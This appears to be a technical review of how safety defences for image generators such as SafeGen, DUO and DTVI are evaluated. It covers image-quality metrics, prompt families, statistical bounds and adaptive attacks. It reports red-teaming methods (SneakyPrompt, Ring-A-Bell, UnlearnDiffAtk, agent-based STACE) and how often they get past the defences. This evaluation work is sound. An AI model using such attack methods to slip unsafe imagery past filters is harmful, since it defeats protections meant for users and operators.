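LPIPS compares pictures in pairs, so the result depends on the pairing. Li and colleagues compare each generated picture with the photograph that its caption describes. Two pictures of "a dog on a beach" differ a great deal, so even the undefended model scores 0.782, and every model they tested scores between 0.777 and 0.801. Park and colleagues compare the defended model's picture with the one that the undefended model makes from the same random noise. This test is more sensitive, because an unchanged model would score 0.

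Two teams have measured what SafeGen does to ordinary pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Team | Model | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No defence | 20.05 | 0.782 | 24.56 |
| Li and colleagues | SafeGen | 20.31 | 0.787 | 24.33 |
| Meng and colleagues | No defence | 25.22 | 0.756 | 31.28 |
| Meng and colleagues | SafeGen | 29.96 | 0.764 | 30.61 |

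The damage is very small in the first test, where FID rises by 0.26, and clearly larger in the second, where it rises by 4.74. Each team had its own method to promote, so an independent test would be more convincing than either.

The undefended model's scores also vary between papers. Park and colleagues report an FID of 13.52 and a CLIP score of 30.95, while Kim and colleagues report 17.56 and 26.48 for the same version. The number of captions differs between papers, and other settings probably do too, so a defence's scores are informative only when compared with the undefended model's scores in the same paper.

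By that standard, DUO does little damage to the model when it removes nudity, with an FID of 13.65 at the setting recommended against attackers who can only submit prompts. The paper prints a CLIP score of 19.88 for this setting, almost certainly a misprint, because a stronger setting scores 30.84. Removing violence can do more damage. At β = 1,000 the FID was 13.37, slightly better than the original model's, but at β = 500, where training can change the model more, it rose to 18.28.

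Combining defences can remove more nudity, but it can also make images match ordinary captions less closely. In a test on 200 SneakyPrompt prompts, SafeGen alone removed 92.8% of detected nudity, and adding the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion raised this to 98.2%. The CLIP score on ordinary captions, which measures how well the images match them, fell from 24.33 to 22.85.

### Harmless requests that look like the harm

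Tests on ordinary captions reveal broad damage. Chen and colleagues found that MACE, an erasure method that learns from unsafe images, had a CLIP score of only 16.39 on 10,000 COCO captions, while milder methods scored around 25. But a defence is most likely to spoil harmless pictures that resemble what it blocks, and everyday captions describe few of those.

Averaging hides this kind of damage. Suppose one caption in 100 describes someone in swimwear, and a defence ruins all of those pictures, lowering their CLIP score from 25 to 17. The average over all captions falls by only 0.08, about a third of the drop that Li and colleagues measured for SafeGen and regarded as negligible. The user study's ratings of harmless images have a similar weakness, because most of the subjects rated (animals, food, people, landscapes, vehicles and rooms) look nothing like nudity.

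Shi and colleagues demonstrated the problem by using several methods to erase one dog breed, the Bluetick, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checking whether a classifier could still recognise other breeds in the model's pictures. After erasure with SPM, a text-dependent method that trains small adapters, the classifier recognised the right breed in only 60.8% of the pictures, compared with 100% for the original model. The CLIP score barely changed, from 34.98 to 34.99. The pictures presumably still showed dogs, which was enough for a high score, but many no longer showed the breed in the prompt.

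Chen and colleagues devised a measure of the same problem for nudity. They calculated how far each defence reduced NudeNet's detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks, and subtracted the reduction for feet, armpits and bellies. A positive score means that the defence removes sexual body parts more thoroughly than harmless ones. The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scored 12.0 percentage points. SalUn, which learns from unsafe pictures, scored −6.4, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it had come to associate the whole body with nudity. They didn't test SafeGen or DUO, but any defence that learns from pictures of naked people could learn the same association.

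Text-based judges also raise more false alarms on harmless content that resembles harmful content, as the CALM study found with terms such as "surgery". SafeGen's false-alarm rate of under 1.4% comes from general harmless prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often requests for life drawings or medical illustrations would trigger false alarms.

SafeGen's developers added pictures of nude sculptures to its harmless training examples, which made it less likely to obscure them. Park and colleagues similarly suggest including harmless lookalikes in DUO's training pairs. Both remedies require developers to think of each harmless category in advance. That is easier than listing every wording of a harmful request, but it brings back a version of the problem that led them to train on pictures.

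## Results across families of unsafe prompts

The SafeGen paper reports that SafeGen removes 97.1% of detected nudity on average across four sets of test prompts. The four separate scores are more informative than the average, because a defence can do well on one prompt family and badly on another.

### Where the test prompts come from

I2P contains prompts that people shared on the website lexica.art. Li and colleagues used all 931 of its sexual prompts. Some only imply nudity. For example, one is a request for a bather by Bouguereau, a nineteenth-century painter known for his nudes.

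Li and colleagues made NSFW-56k themselves from about 56,000 pornographic pictures. A program wrote several captions for each picture, and they kept the one that CLIP rated the best match. The captions often describe a whole scene and don't try to disguise it. The other families in the table come from automated searches.

| Family | Source | Size | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | Users | 4,703 prompts, 931 of them sexual | Requests as people write them, with nudity often only implied |
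| NSFW-56k | Captions of pornographic pictures | About 56,000 | Detailed, undisguised descriptions |
| SneakyPrompt, natural words | Automated search | 400 in SafeGen's tests, including the invented-word version | Real words in place of explicit ones |
| SneakyPrompt, invented words | Automated search | Included above | Made-up words in place of explicit ones |
| Ring-A-Bell | Automated search | 95 for nudity and 250 for violence in DUO's tests | Partly nonsensical text whose encoding is close to a harmful concept |
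| MMA-Diffusion | Automated search | 200 in DTVI's tests | Prompts without sensitive words whose encoding resembles an explicit prompt's |
| P4D | Automated search | 151 in DTVI's tests | Prompts that got past a safety mechanism |

Two papers that name the same family may not have used the same prompts. *SafeText* (2025), which retrains the text encoder, used 229 prompts from I2P. SneakyPrompt prompts vary even more, because SneakyPrompt is a search method that produces new prompts on each run. SafeGen's developers ran the search themselves, while DUO's developers used 200 prompts that SneakyPrompt's developers had found on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

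### SafeGen on four families

Li and colleagues tested SafeGen and other defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the nudity removal rate as the score. The table adds each defence's mean and the gap between its best and worst scores:

| Defence | SneakyPrompt, natural | SneakyPrompt, invented | I2P, sexual | NSFW-56k | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.7% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 6.7 |
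| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 81.8% | 80.3% | 82.6% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 9.0 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 84.2% | 85.3% | 63.9% | 74.4% | 77.0% | 21.4 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 71.2% | 71.4% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 72.6% | 3.5 |

SafeGen has the highest score on every family. The two text-dependent defences have similar means, but Erased Stable Diffusion removed less than two-thirds of the nudity on I2P, while Safe Latent Diffusion removed at least 73.6% on every family. The lowest score matters more than the mean for protection against unfamiliar prompts.

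The scores of SafeGen and the safety checker, the two defences that ignore the prompt, vary least between families, which fits the argument for ignoring it. But the safety checker's consistency has limited value because it missed more than a quarter of the nudity in every family.

SafeGen looks less consistent across prompt sets when measured by the nudity that remains. It left 0.6% on NSFW-56k and 7.3% on I2P, about twelve times as much. For Safe Latent Diffusion, the largest remainder was only about 1.5 times the smallest.

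The text-dependent defences did not do worst on the prompts designed to evade them. Erased Stable Diffusion did better on both SneakyPrompt versions than on I2P or NSFW-56k, and invented words made little difference to its results. *PromptGuard* (2025), which describes a defence built on a learned text encoding, also reports almost no unsafe images from SneakyPrompt's invented-word version. One possible reason is that SneakyPrompt often changes only part of the original sentence, so the remaining text still contains clues.

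SafeGen may score highest on NSFW-56k and lowest on I2P more because of the kinds of pictures the prompts describe than because of their wording. It was trained on pornographic photographs, and the NSFW-56k captions describe similar photographs. Many I2P prompts request paintings and illustrations, where a nude body can look quite different. If this explains the lower score, SafeGen doesn't block some of the visual features that appear in I2P images, and ignoring the prompt can't fix that.

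Detector errors are another possible explanation, because many I2P prompts produce little nudity even without a defence. Using a strict detection threshold and six body-part labels, *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports only 209 exposed parts in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images for all 4,703 prompts. In SafeGen's images of people from harmless prompts, NudeNet made 14 to 28 apparently false detections per 1,500 images, a rate equivalent to 9 to 17 in 931 images. If the undefended model's images for the sexual prompts contained 200 detected parts, the remaining 7.3% would be about 15 parts, which could all be errors.

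Li and colleagues also tested whether prompt length matters, using the CLIP score on NSFW-56k. SafeGen lowered the score from 26.40 to 16.11 for prompts of up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and from 27.56 to 18.34 for prompts of 61 to 70 tokens. Its images therefore departed slightly less from long prompts than from short ones.

### Two scores for SafeGen on the same prompts

The 98.2% score on natural-word SneakyPrompt prompts may not come from the image-trained edit alone. Li and colleagues also tested SafeGen in combination with text-dependent defences, using three images per prompt. In that experiment, the edit alone, which they label "Vision-Only", scored 92.8%. It reached 98.2% only when combined with the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, so that result depends on text.

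Two more of SafeGen's main results match combined versions instead of the edit alone:

| Measure | Main result for SafeGen | Edit alone | Combined version with the same figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity removal, SneakyPrompt natural | 98.2% | 92.8% | Strongest Safe Latent Diffusion |
| CLIP score, SneakyPrompt natural | 16.83 | 17.79 | Second-strongest Safe Latent Diffusion |
| LPIPS, ordinary captions | 0.787 | 0.805 | Weakest Safe Latent Diffusion |

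Three exact matches look suspicious, but they involve three different settings, so no single combination explains the main results. The paper does not state whether Safe Latent Diffusion was on for the main tests. Its appendix gives only the settings for preparing the data and training the edit.

The published code doesn't settle the question either. The example on SafeGen's Hugging Face model card runs the edited weights with Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting and names the result "SafeGen_SLD_max". The example also leaves a safety checker on unless the user disables it. But the code's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *safegen_ccs2024* reproduces, load the edited model into the ordinary Stable Diffusion program and describe a release that changes only the self-attention layers.

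Li and colleagues report a third figure in their comparison of loss weights, where the default version scored 99.0% on natural-word prompts with one image per prompt. They don't mention adding another defence in that comparison, so the edit alone may sometimes do as well as the main table suggests. Different random starts could explain part of the difference between the figures.

The reported results may also contain copying errors. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a removal rate of 58.8% in the combination experiment but 64.9% in the main table, where 58.8% is the score of Safe Latent Diffusion's second-strongest setting.

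The 92.8% is the most reliable figure for the edit alone, because it is the only one the paper explicitly labels that way. SafeGen still leads on this family at that figure, well above Erased Stable Diffusion at 84.2% and Safe Latent Diffusion at 81.8%. But if the main results for the other three families also include Safe Latent Diffusion, they overstate the effect of the image-trained edit alone.

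### How many captions did the test use?

SafeGen's best score, 99.4%, comes from NSFW-56k, where the number of exposed parts fell from 4,533 to 27. The paper doesn't report how many of the 56,000 captions these counts cover.

If Li and colleagues ran all the prompts, at most 4,533 of the undefended model's 56,000 images (about 8%) contained a detected body part. That would be surprisingly low for captions of pornographic pictures, especially as the labels include bellies and male chests. Either the detector missed many body parts or they ran only a sample of the prompts.

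The removal rate is 99.4% either way, but the remaining risk depends on the number of images tested. If the 27 detected parts came from 56,000 images, at most 0.05% of SafeGen's images contained detected nudity, compared with up to 2.7% if they came from 1,000 images.

Other researchers can't easily check the result, because the developers share the prompts only on request and with conditions. Independent tests of SafeGen have used other families of prompts.

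### DUO on searched prompts

Park and colleagues tested mainly on attacks. For nudity they used 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts and 200 SneakyPrompt prompts, and for violence 250 Ring-A-Bell prompts. They also tested both versions with Concept Inversion, which requires access to the model's weights. For nudity, an appendix adds UnlearnDiffAtk, which also requires the weights.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DUO's defence success rate for nudity was close to 90% against every attack in the main tests. Repeating the training with four random seeds gave similar results. With one image for each of the 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts, a 90% success rate means about ten unsafe images. With a sample that small, the true failure rate on prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere between about 5% and 18%.

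The rate for violence was lower. Park and colleagues suggest this is because violence is more abstract and complex than nudity, but the question given to GPT-4o was broad, so it may also have counted some harmless pictures as failures.

DUO's ordinary-prompt tests cover less variety than SafeGen's, because all the prompts came from automated searches. DUO uses I2P only as source material for Concept Inversion. The 90% is therefore weak evidence of how DUO handles a user who simply asks for a nude painting. It also can't be compared directly with SafeGen's scores, which are nudity removal rates.

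*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests defences of DUO's type on more families of unsafe prompts: I2P, two versions of MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell, P4D and SneakyPrompt. None of these were used in training. The tests use generators that need only a few denoising steps, such as SD-Turbo. The paper's own method, CePU, removed nudity while keeping the pose and background, whereas the competing methods often let unsafe content through.

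### DTVI: combining text and image defences

Tan, Wang and Wang (2026), in *DTVI*, combine a text defence with one that acts inside the denoising network. Neither changes the model's weights. The text part finds a direction w_c in the encoding space for each category of harm c, and subtracts whatever lies along those directions from the encoded prompt X:

X′ = X − λ Σ_c (Xw_c)w_cᵀ

where λ sets the strength. It then moves the encoding further from typical unsafe prompts, with a limit of 10% on the total change.

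The visual part works on the output h of the cross-attention layers. For each category it has a direction v_c, which is the average difference between the outputs for unsafe and safe prompts. At each denoising step it computes

h′ = h − Σ_c max(0, β⟨h, v_c⟩)v_c

where ⟨h, v_c⟩ measures how far h points in the unsafe direction. Tan and colleagues set β to 2, which reverses the unsafe part instead of merely removing it. For example, with one category and a value of 0.5, the method subtracts 1.0 and leaves −0.5.

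The visual part is not fully prompt-independent. It never inspects the words themselves, but cross-attention is where the words enter the picture, and pairs of prompts determined its directions. Even so, testing the two parts separately gives a rare comparison between a text defence and an image defence on the same model and prompts. The scores below are the percentage fall in unsafe images, as judged by the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

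| Parts in use | I2P, sexual | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | FID on ordinary captions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 80.0% | 55.6% | 27.0% | 19.30 |
| Visual only | 74.0% | 90.0% | 68.8% | 12.66 |
| Both | 94.7% | 97.5% | 86.7% | 20.54 |

The text part did slightly better on prompts from users. The visual part did much better on prompts found by search, as the argument for image defences predicts. It also changed ordinary pictures less, as measured by FID between the model's own pictures before and after the defence.

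This is good evidence that acting on the image can help against disguised prompts, but it doesn't show that text defences must fail. SafeRedir, a text-dependent method that redirects prompts it classifies as unsafe, cut unsafe images by 88.3% on MMA-Diffusion and 93.0% on P4D in the same study. It beat the full version of DTVI on P4D, and its FID on ordinary captions was only 4.43.

DTVI's scores also vary between prompt families for the same type of harm. It cut violent images by 89.3% on user prompts from I2P but by only 62.4% on Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts. Across all seven I2P categories, the average reduction was 88.6%, with the lowest for harassment (77.8%) and the highest for hate (100%).

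Tan and colleagues describe all their test sets as outside the distribution that DTVI learned from. But in their study of different settings, the score at the default strength is 86.73%, exactly the same as the P4D score. They may therefore have used P4D to help choose the settings, in which case the P4D prompts were not fully unseen.

### Independent tests of SafeGen and DUO

Tan and colleagues also tested SafeGen, with far worse results than its developers reported. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the undefended model:

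| Defence | I2P, sexual | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | −37.6% | 37.0% | 78.9% | 29.8% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | −12.3% | 31.3% | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 84.5% | 87.5% | 43.1% | 52.3% |
| SafeRedir | 79.1% | 96.2% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| DTVI | 94.7% | 98.8% | 97.5% | 86.7% |

A negative score means the defended model produced more unsafe images than the undefended one. SafeGen's mean here is 27.0%, but 48.6% without I2P, so the choice of families strongly affects the average.

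Tan and colleagues inspected 36 images behind SafeGen's negative score and found 20 of them unsafe. The judge was therefore wrong about nearly half, but some of the failures were real. They suggest that suppressing some visual features may release similar unsafe ones that share the same self-attention layers, but they didn't test this.

A simpler reason could be that the test compared different versions of the model. Tan and colleagues refer to SafeGen's publicly available weights, and SafeGen's developers edited version 1.4. If the test used those weights, it compared an edited version 1.4 with an undefended version 1.5, and part of the difference may come from the model version rather than the defence.

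The samples may differ as well. Tan and colleagues say they drew 200 prompts from each I2P category. SafeGen's I2P result of −37.64%, which is an increase in unsafe images, requires at least 178 unsafe images before the defence and 245 after it. One image for each of 200 prompts would give only 200 images, so the result must come from more images per prompt or a larger set of prompts.

None of this fully explains the gap on SneakyPrompt, where SafeGen's developers report a removal rate of 98% and Tan and colleagues report a fall of 37%. Leaving out Safe Latent Diffusion would lower the developers' figure only to 92.8%. Counting images instead of body parts could lower it further, but participants in the SafeGen user study found almost none of its images explicit. Each team also ran its own SneakyPrompt searches, so SafeGen may have faced harder prompts in the later test.

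Meng and colleagues tested SafeGen on Ring-A-Bell as well as on SneakyPrompt, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their automatic judge flagged 24% of SafeGen's images from the nudity prompts and 91% from the violence prompts. The violence result is unsurprising, since SafeGen learned only from sexual images. The 24% suggests that SafeGen fails on nudity more often than its developers' scores indicate, although this judge may have wrongly flagged many of SafeGen's images.

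DUO also did worse when other researchers tested it. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) scores DUO at 56.2% for how thoroughly it removed nudity, compared with 85.4% for RECE, a text-dependent edit. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against DUO 98.3% of the time. Park and colleagues had reported that DUO gave the best balance between safety and image quality under the same attack. Both results could be true, because a defence can beat its competitors and still fail against most attacks.

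The paper that retested DUO also warns against relying on low attack success rates alone. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded only 4.2% of the time against SalUn and 5.3% against another method, ANT, but the paper attributes these low rates to damage so severe that the models had effectively collapsed.

These independent results come from papers that introduce rival defences, so their authors had little reason to look for the settings that best suit SafeGen or DUO. The developers of SafeGen and DUO had an incentive to find those settings when they ran their own tests. A neutral test would run the image-trained edits alone on the same base model, with the same prompts from every family, and have people check a sample of the images.

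## What a fixed list of harmful prompts cannot show

A neutral test of SafeGen or DUO would still need a list of prompts, and the usual lists are becoming outdated. Researchers assembled most of them to test Stable Diffusion 1.4 and closely related models. On newer generators, many of these prompts produce harmless images even without a defence.

### Old prompts on new generators

In September 2026, *InGuard* compared six sets of pornographic prompts on five current generators without any defence. The table gives each set's hit ratio, the share of its prompts that yield an unsafe image:

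| Prompt set | Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen-Image | HunyuanImage-2.1 | FLUX.2-klein | InternVL-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 16.5% | 4.3% | 12.8% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 11.2% | 2.7% | 25.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| T2ISafety | 16.0% | 12.8% | 19.2% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| Six-CD | 46.3% | 26.1% | 55.3% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 50.0% | 44.8% | 60.3% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| RevGen | 64.1% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 30.5% | 47.1% |

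T2ISafety uses prompts from real users, and Six-CD combines hand-picked prompts with templates. InGuard's developers made RevGen themselves.

A low hit ratio makes any defence look good, as in the earlier FLUX.1 Dev example. If h is the hit ratio and a defence stops a share r of the unsafe images, then

defence success rate = 1 − h(1 − r)

For I2P on FLUX.2-klein, h is 3.2%, so a defence that does nothing scores 96.8% and one that stops half of the unsafe images scores 98.4%. With RevGen, the same two defences would score 69.5% and 84.8%.

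A removal rate avoids this problem, but it is imprecise when there are few unsafe images. Two hundred I2P prompts would produce only about six unsafe images on FLUX.2-klein. If a defence stopped all six, its true miss rate on such images could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. RevGen's 2,400 pornographic prompts would produce about 730 unsafe images on the same model, and stopping all of them would lower that upper limit to about 0.4%.

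The hit ratios are based on small samples. For the first three generators, the percentages are consistent with samples of 188 prompts from each older set, or 58 from Ring-A-Bell. I2P's 4.3% on Qwen-Image would then mean eight pictures.

Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCO*, found a similar decline with another judge, NudeNet. They measured how often undefended generators produced nudity before adding their own defence:

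| Prompt set | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 76.7% | 21.2% | 5.4% | 11.9% |
| SafeGen's captions of pornographic pictures | 63.0% | 20.5% | 11.5% | 29.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 89.5% | 86.3% | 45.3% | 93.7% |

Ring-A-Bell is the exception in both tables because its prompts still work on many newer models, but they produce a narrow range of pictures. *InGuard* reports the Vendi Score, which estimates how many clearly different kinds of picture a set contains. Ring-A-Bell's pictures scored 12–16, depending on the generator, and RevGen's scored 45–80. A defence could therefore do well on Ring-A-Bell by blocking only a few kinds of picture.

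SafeGen's developers probably got their best score from only a sample of their 56,000 captions. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 63.0% comes from the first 200 captions. If those are typical and 63% of the images show at least one exposed part, the original model's 4,533 exposed parts can come from at most about 7,200 images.

Researchers can also get more unsafe images by making the generator less safe, as Azam and colleagues did with their copy of FLUX.1-dev. They report that the defence cut the nudity rate on I2P by 30% in relative terms, to 39.6%, so the rate without it was about 57%. That rate gives a defence many unsafe images to prevent, but a defence that works on the adapted copy may behave differently on the model that operators use.

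### New prompts from real images

RevGen's developers began with pictures from the internet. A vision-language model wrote prompts in English and Chinese meant to reproduce each picture's objects, actions, setting and style. There were too few pictures of protected cartoon characters, so a language model wrote those characters into ordinary prompts. A program then grouped similar prompts and took a limited number from each group. The test set has 10,000 prompts, including harmless ones that come close to a forbidden category.

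Like SafeGen's captions, RevGen's prompts describe existing pictures, so probably few of them only hint at the content.

No source image contributed prompts to both the training set and the test set. Without this rule, a classifier could be trained on the Chinese version of a prompt and then tested on the English version. The developers also removed prompts from one set if their wording closely matched prompts in the other. The test prompts are therefore new to InGuard, but they belong to the same family as the prompts it was trained on.

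This is one reason to want a replication by an outside team. Another is that a single AI model, Qwen3.7-Plus, labelled the prompts and judged the images, so any systematic error it makes could affect both InGuard's training and its score. The developers checked about 1,000 labelled images by hand and found the labels more than 98% accurate. But InGuard's reported failure rate is only 1.2–2.1%, so labelling errors could be about as common as the failures themselves.

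The developers also used the same random seed, the number that sets the starting noise, for every image. They leave for future work the question of whether the defence withstands prompts reworded to get past it. An outside team could apply the same procedure to its own pictures, with a different judge and several seeds.

### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose that a defence produces no unsafe image for any of I2P's 931 sexual prompts, with one image per prompt. If similar requests fail with probability p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^931. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

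p = 1 − 0.05^(1/931) ≈ 0.32%

Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer. A rate of 0.32% would mean about 3,200 unsafe images per million similar requests, so a perfect score on I2P doesn't rule out a serious problem for a popular service. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, researchers would have to generate about three million images without a failure.

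The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across requests. A rate of 0.32% could mean that every request fails about once in 310 tries, or that about one request in 310 fails every time and the rest never do. The second case is worse if people share the prompts that get past the defence.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, random examples of what people ask for. I2P's prompts all come from one website, and many may resemble one another. If the 931 prompts carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the upper bound would rise to about 3%.

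A defence's result on one kind of prompt does not limit how badly it can do on another. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested SafeGen on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts from four categories. On sexual prompts, SafeGen lowered the share of unsafe images from 72.6% to 2.5%, a much better result than Tan and colleagues found. On political prompts, the share fell only from 32.8% to 32.3%, a difference of one image if each category had 201 prompts, as the percentages suggest. SafeGen's developers never meant it to stop political images, but an operator who saw only the result for sexual prompts could not have predicted the result for political ones.

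### More than one image per prompt

A prompt that gives an unsafe image 5% of the time will pass a one-image test 95% of the time. With twenty images, the chance of seeing at least one unsafe result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. It takes 59 images to raise that chance to 95%.

One image per prompt still gives a fair estimate of the average risk. If each of a hundred prompts has a 5% chance of producing an unsafe image, about five of the images will be unsafe, which is the right rate. But the other 95 or so prompts will appear safe, although they are just as risky. For a fixed number of images, using more prompts usually gives a better estimate of the average, while making more images per prompt shows whether a few prompts account for most of the risk.

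The number of images also matters when researchers choose prompts for a list. According to *InGuard*, Six-CD includes a prompt only if at least four of five images are unsafe. This raises the hit ratio, but a prompt that produces unsafe images half the time has a 19% chance of being included, and one that does so 5% of the time has practically none. The list therefore contains mainly prompts that reliably produce unsafe images, at least on the model used to select them.

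Choosing prompts by a single image can also make a defence look better than it is. DiSCO, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, adds words to the end of a prompt to steer the generator towards a safe picture. In one experiment, they took 340 prompts whose first image from Stable Diffusion 1.4 was unsafe. With DiSCO's endings, 36.9% of the new images were safe, compared with 26.8% with random endings. Some of those prompts would probably have given a safe picture the second time without any added words. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing prompts with one set of random starts and measuring the defence with another.

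### Prompts found on another model

Testing on a fixed list estimates the average risk of the prompts on it, but the guarantee discussed earlier depends on the riskiest of all possible prompts. An adaptive test looks for high-risk prompts by searching against the defended model.

A transferred prompt is found by searching one model and then used to test another. It can reveal weaknesses the two models share, but it may miss those that only the defended model has. A defence that changes how the generator responds could block the old prompts while new ones still produce unsafe images.

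Much of the evidence for SafeGen and DUO comes from prompts made without those defences in mind. Users wrote SafeGen's I2P prompts, and a captioning program wrote its NSFW-56k prompts. DUO was tested on ready-made prompts from the developers of Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt, two methods that search for unsafe prompts. Passing these tests is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that either defence would pass an adaptive test, in which the prompts are designed to defeat it.

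Researchers have also tested DUO with adaptive attacks. In Park and colleagues' nudity tests, it held up well against Concept Inversion, but UnlearnDiffAtk nearly always succeeded when another team ran it.

One prompt that reliably produces an unsafe image disproves the claim that a defence works on all prompts, but a failed search shows only that the method used found no such prompt within its budget.

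### Searching against the defended model

*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes STACE, a system in which language-model agents design the tests. One agent proposes a way to probe the image generator, and another criticises the proposal. Other agents write and run the code, and a summary of the results informs the next proposal. STACE tries ten proposals and makes ten images for each.

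They compared STACE with five other methods on copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with one concept removed by Erased Stable Diffusion. Each method produced 100 images per concept. The results for nudity and violence show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test method | Images still showing nudity | Images still showing violence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written directly by GPT-5 | 7% | 2% |
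| WhenConceptsErased | 10% | 27% |
| Coreference Prompt | 38% | 28% |
| JailFuzzer | 52% | 69% |
| STACE | 67% | 20% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 84% | 54% |

All six nudity results come from the same erasure setting. Its defence success rate would be 93% by the first method and 16% by the last. A paper that reported only one of these tests could call the defence very good or nearly useless, depending on which test it used.

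STACE found the most failures on average across ten concepts, 51.1% of images compared with 45.9% for Ring-A-Bell. But its advantage came mainly from artists' styles and cartoon characters, and other methods did better on nudity and violence. Using agents doesn't guarantee a stronger test of every harm, so researchers still need several methods.

Xue and colleagues also ran STACE against five other erasure methods and against stronger and weaker versions of Erased Stable Diffusion. In these tests, they counted a proposal as successful if at least one of its ten images showed the erased concept. By this measure, 68% of proposals succeeded against the standard version of Erased Stable Diffusion, 57% against UCE and 34% against MACE. They did not test SafeGen or DUO, so these results can't show how well either would withstand such a search.

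The automatic judge's mistakes can inflate this score, because each proposal gives it ten images to misjudge. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless images, a proposal that found nothing would still count as a success 18% of the time. But a proposal whose code doesn't run can't succeed, which makes the defence look stronger. Only 73% of proposals ran against MACE, compared with all of them against UCE. Among proposals that ran, the success rates were about 47% against MACE and 57% against UCE, a much smaller gap than in the original scores.

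Jing and colleagues ran adaptive tests on their own text-dependent defence, PromptSafe. It adds a learned vector to the encoded prompt, and a classifier called the gate strengthens the vector when the prompt looks harmful. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of unsafe images rose from 6.25% to 9.13% when they disturbed the training of the vector, and to 11.00% when they altered encoded prompts to mislead the gate. In the second test, the gate's accuracy on harmful prompts fell from 99.1% to 69.6%.

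These figures show where PromptSafe is vulnerable, but they don't measure the risk from an ordinary user, who can type words but can't alter the encoding directly or interfere with training. The starting rate of 6.25% is higher than the 1.99% that PromptSafe scored on sexual prompts in its main test, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The search ran for only 20 steps, and a longer one might have found more failures.

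### Holding back prompt families and kinds of harm

Researchers can also test a defence on material they kept out of its training. Jing and colleagues trained PromptSafe on sexual, violent, political and disturbing prompts, then tested it on five other I2P categories: self-harm, shocking content, hate, illegal activity and harassment. PromptSafe cut the share of unsafe images from 14.5% to 2.0% on those categories, and from 88.0% to 1.5% on MMA-Diffusion, a set of sexual prompts also kept out of training.

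This is encouraging for a text-dependent defence, since such defences should struggle with unfamiliar requests if the argument for ignoring prompts is right. But "shocking" is close to "disturbing", so not every category was truly new. The hit ratio for the five categories was also low, so a defence that did nothing would have scored 85.5%. The classifier that judged the results and the one that screened PromptSafe's training prompts both come from the same earlier study, *Unsafe Diffusion*.

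Zhang and colleagues tested DiSCO on new families of prompts rather than new kinds of harm. For each generator, DiSCO uses 25 safe and 25 unsafe reference images, made from I2P prompts and labelled by people. When a prompt produces an unsafe picture, DiSCO tries different endings for the prompt and chooses one whose picture looks more like the safe images and less like the unsafe ones. Using the same reference images, the researchers tested DiSCO on 181 prompts that GPT-4 wrote for the SneakyPrompt study and on 200 of SafeGen's captions.

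On four undefended generators, DiSCO reduced the average share of unsafe images by 47.1% for the first set and 38.2% for the second. The reduction varied widely between generators. On the GPT-4 prompts, the share fell from 63.5% to 30.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 8.3% to 7.9% on Stable Diffusion 3. The older model dominates the average because it had far more unsafe images to remove.

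The test shows that reference images from one prompt family can help with another, but both families ask for nudity, so it doesn't show that DiSCO would work on a different harm. DiSCO also runs a new search for each flagged prompt, using 180 quick trial pictures, so it adjusts to every test prompt even though the reference images stay the same.

The scoring limits the result further, because DiSCO replaces the pictures that NudeNet flags and NudeNet then scores the replacements. An operator who already runs NudeNet could block every flagged picture and reach a failure rate of zero by the same measure. DiSCO's advantage over blocking is that the user may get a safe picture instead of a refusal.

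A prompt family held out from one defence's training may have been used to build another. *SafeGuider* (2025) used 2,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts to build the classifier for its text-dependent defence, whereas PromptSafe used the same family as a held-out test. Comparing the two on MMA-Diffusion would therefore favour SafeGuider, even if both were tested on the same prompts.

### What fixed lists do well

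Fixed lists are still worth using because they are quick to run. In InGuard's measurements, current generators take roughly 5 to 28 seconds per image, so generating one image for each of I2P's 931 sexual prompts takes between one and eight hours on a single processor. A developer can repeat the test after every change to a model to see whether a defence has stopped working.

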